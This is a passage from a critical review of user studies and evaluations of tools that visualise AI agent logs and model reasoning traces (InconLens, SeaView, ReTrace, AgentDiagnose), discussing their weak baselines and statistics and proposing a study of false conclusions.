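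The study had no second tool for comparison, so these ratings can't show that InconLens reduced anyone's workload. One participant said that comparing logs by hand used to take hours. This is believable, but the participant was comparing a memory of their own projects with a prepared example. The sessions do show that people outside the team could learn the tool in about an hour.

*SeaView* reports a survey in which ten researchers and developers answered questions about two tasks from their own work:

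| | Finding technical failures | Comparing two experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Called the task useful | 10 | 9 |
| Had done it themselves | 8 | 7 |
| Had written scripts or adjusted their workflow for it | 6 | 5 |
| Usual time per experiment | 15 minutes on average | 10 to 30 minutes |

Two people said the first task took them 30 minutes to an hour when they were new to agents. The survey is good evidence that developers need this information and spend time collecting it. It didn't measure anyone using SeaView, so these times are at best an upper limit on how much time the tool could save.

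A 2024 study of the earlier viewer, which draws the inhabitants of a simulated town as coloured curves, was stronger. Fourteen new participants used both the viewer and a baseline with a replay and plain-text logs, in random order and with different questions of similar difficulty. The viewer reduced the average time by 33% to 78%, depending on the question. About six of the 14 failed to identify the cause of an agent's behaviour with the baseline. Nearly all thought it was impossible to use the baseline to trace how news of a party had spread through the town, but nine managed it with the viewer.

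One task in that study came close to open exploration, because participants had to find an unexpected behaviour and explain it. One participant noticed that an agent could observe another through a wall. But since everyone had to find something unexpected, the study can't show how often people would see a strange pattern where there was none.

### Reading a single reasoning trace

The most carefully controlled of these studies, *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), is about single reasoning texts. It visualised the long reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before it answers a question. A language model divided each text into phases, such as exploring a solution and verifying it, and summarised each phase. Readers could open the phases from a timeline or a set of nested blocks.

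Eighteen people each read three texts, about a mathematics problem, a reading exercise and a logic puzzle. Each person saw one as raw text, one as a timeline and one as nested blocks, and the order varied to balance out practice:

| Measure | Raw text | Timeline | Nested blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median quality of participants' summaries (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Median error in the share of steps spent on verification | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
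| People who found the step where the model became confident | 11 | 8 | 13 |
| People who judged the answer's correctness accurately | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Median workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| People who preferred it | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The visualisations made the work feel easier and seem to have helped people describe the model's approach. They didn't make people significantly faster or better at judging the answer, though the problems were so easy that they left little room for improvement.

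The result for the share of verification is less impressive than it looks, because the tool displayed this share (65.3% for one text and 88.3% for another). Rounding either number down gives an error of exactly 0.3 points, so many participants probably copied it from the screen. The correct answer also seems to come from the tool's own labels. If the language model had labelled the phases wrongly, participants who copied its number would still have scored well, while careful readers of the raw text would have lost points.

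People who used the timeline did worst at finding where the model became confident. Some of these mistakes are debatable, because four participants who used a visualisation chose a much earlier step, and one said the model had already solved the problem by then. Still, six people liked the timeline best, so studies need to measure preference and accuracy separately. The favourable ratings for Graphectory Viewer and InconLens are therefore hard to interpret.

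### AgentDiagnose's scores and training data

Ou and colleagues evaluated AgentDiagnose by scoring 30 trajectories by hand on five qualities and comparing their scores with those of the tool's language model judge. The correlation averaged 0.57 and was highest, at 0.78, for breaking a task into parts. The evaluation did not include a user study.

With only 30 trajectories, these figures are rough. The 95% interval for the 0.39 correlation on backtracking and exploration runs from about 0.03 to 0.66, so the judge could be nearly useless or fairly good at recognising them. The paper also doesn't report how closely two people's scores agree. If those also correlate at about 0.6, the judge agrees with a person as well as another person would, and the qualities are too vague to score reliably.

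Ou and colleagues then used the judge to select training data. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on all 46,000 examples in a collection of web tasks, and another on the 6,000 that the judge scored highest. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, the copy trained on all the examples completed 7.8% of the tasks, and the copy trained on the selected examples completed 8.7%. They conclude that examples with higher scores make better training data.

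WebArena has 812 tasks, so the rates correspond to about 63 and 71 successes. Treating the two sets of results as independent, the gap would have to be about 22 tasks, not eight, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The paper also doesn't report results for a model trained on 6,000 randomly chosen examples. A random subset might have done just as well, for example because the full collection contains a lot of repetition, and then the result would not be due to the scores. The finding that 13% of the data was enough for similar performance is still useful.

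Both results concern the judge. Neither involved the embedding plot, the word clouds or the timeline, so a high correlation or a better-trained model wouldn't show that the plots help anyone.

### How often plots mislead people

None of these experiments scored the conclusions users drew from an embedding plot, a word cloud or a flow diagram of agent runs. The experiments also used weak baselines, such as plain text or a replay. A developer today could ask a language model to read the logs or have a coding agent write a search script, so a plot is worth the effort only if it beats those methods or adds something to them.

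The most important gap is that these studies don't measure how often users draw false conclusions. Graphectory's users had to find a run that fitted a description, and Zhong and colleagues measured how soon a reviewer would reach a confirmed case in a group known to contain one. A tool could do very well on both measures and still lead people to believe in differences that don't exist.

Suppose users report a difference in 80% of the plots that contain a real one and in 30% of the plots that don't. If one in five plots contains a real difference, 60% of the reported differences will be false. Distorted projections, errors in summaries and loops that look like habits could all raise the 30% rate.

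Researchers could measure that rate with a fairly simple study. They would shuffle the group labels among whole runs of the same task, which removes any true difference between the groups. They would then mix the resulting plots with plots of data in which they had added a known behaviour to a known share of runs. Users would write down what they would report to a colleague, with and without access to the raw logs. The shuffled plots would give the rate of false alarms, and the other plots would give the rate of missed differences. Comparing the reports from the two access conditions would show how many mistakes people catch by opening the logs.
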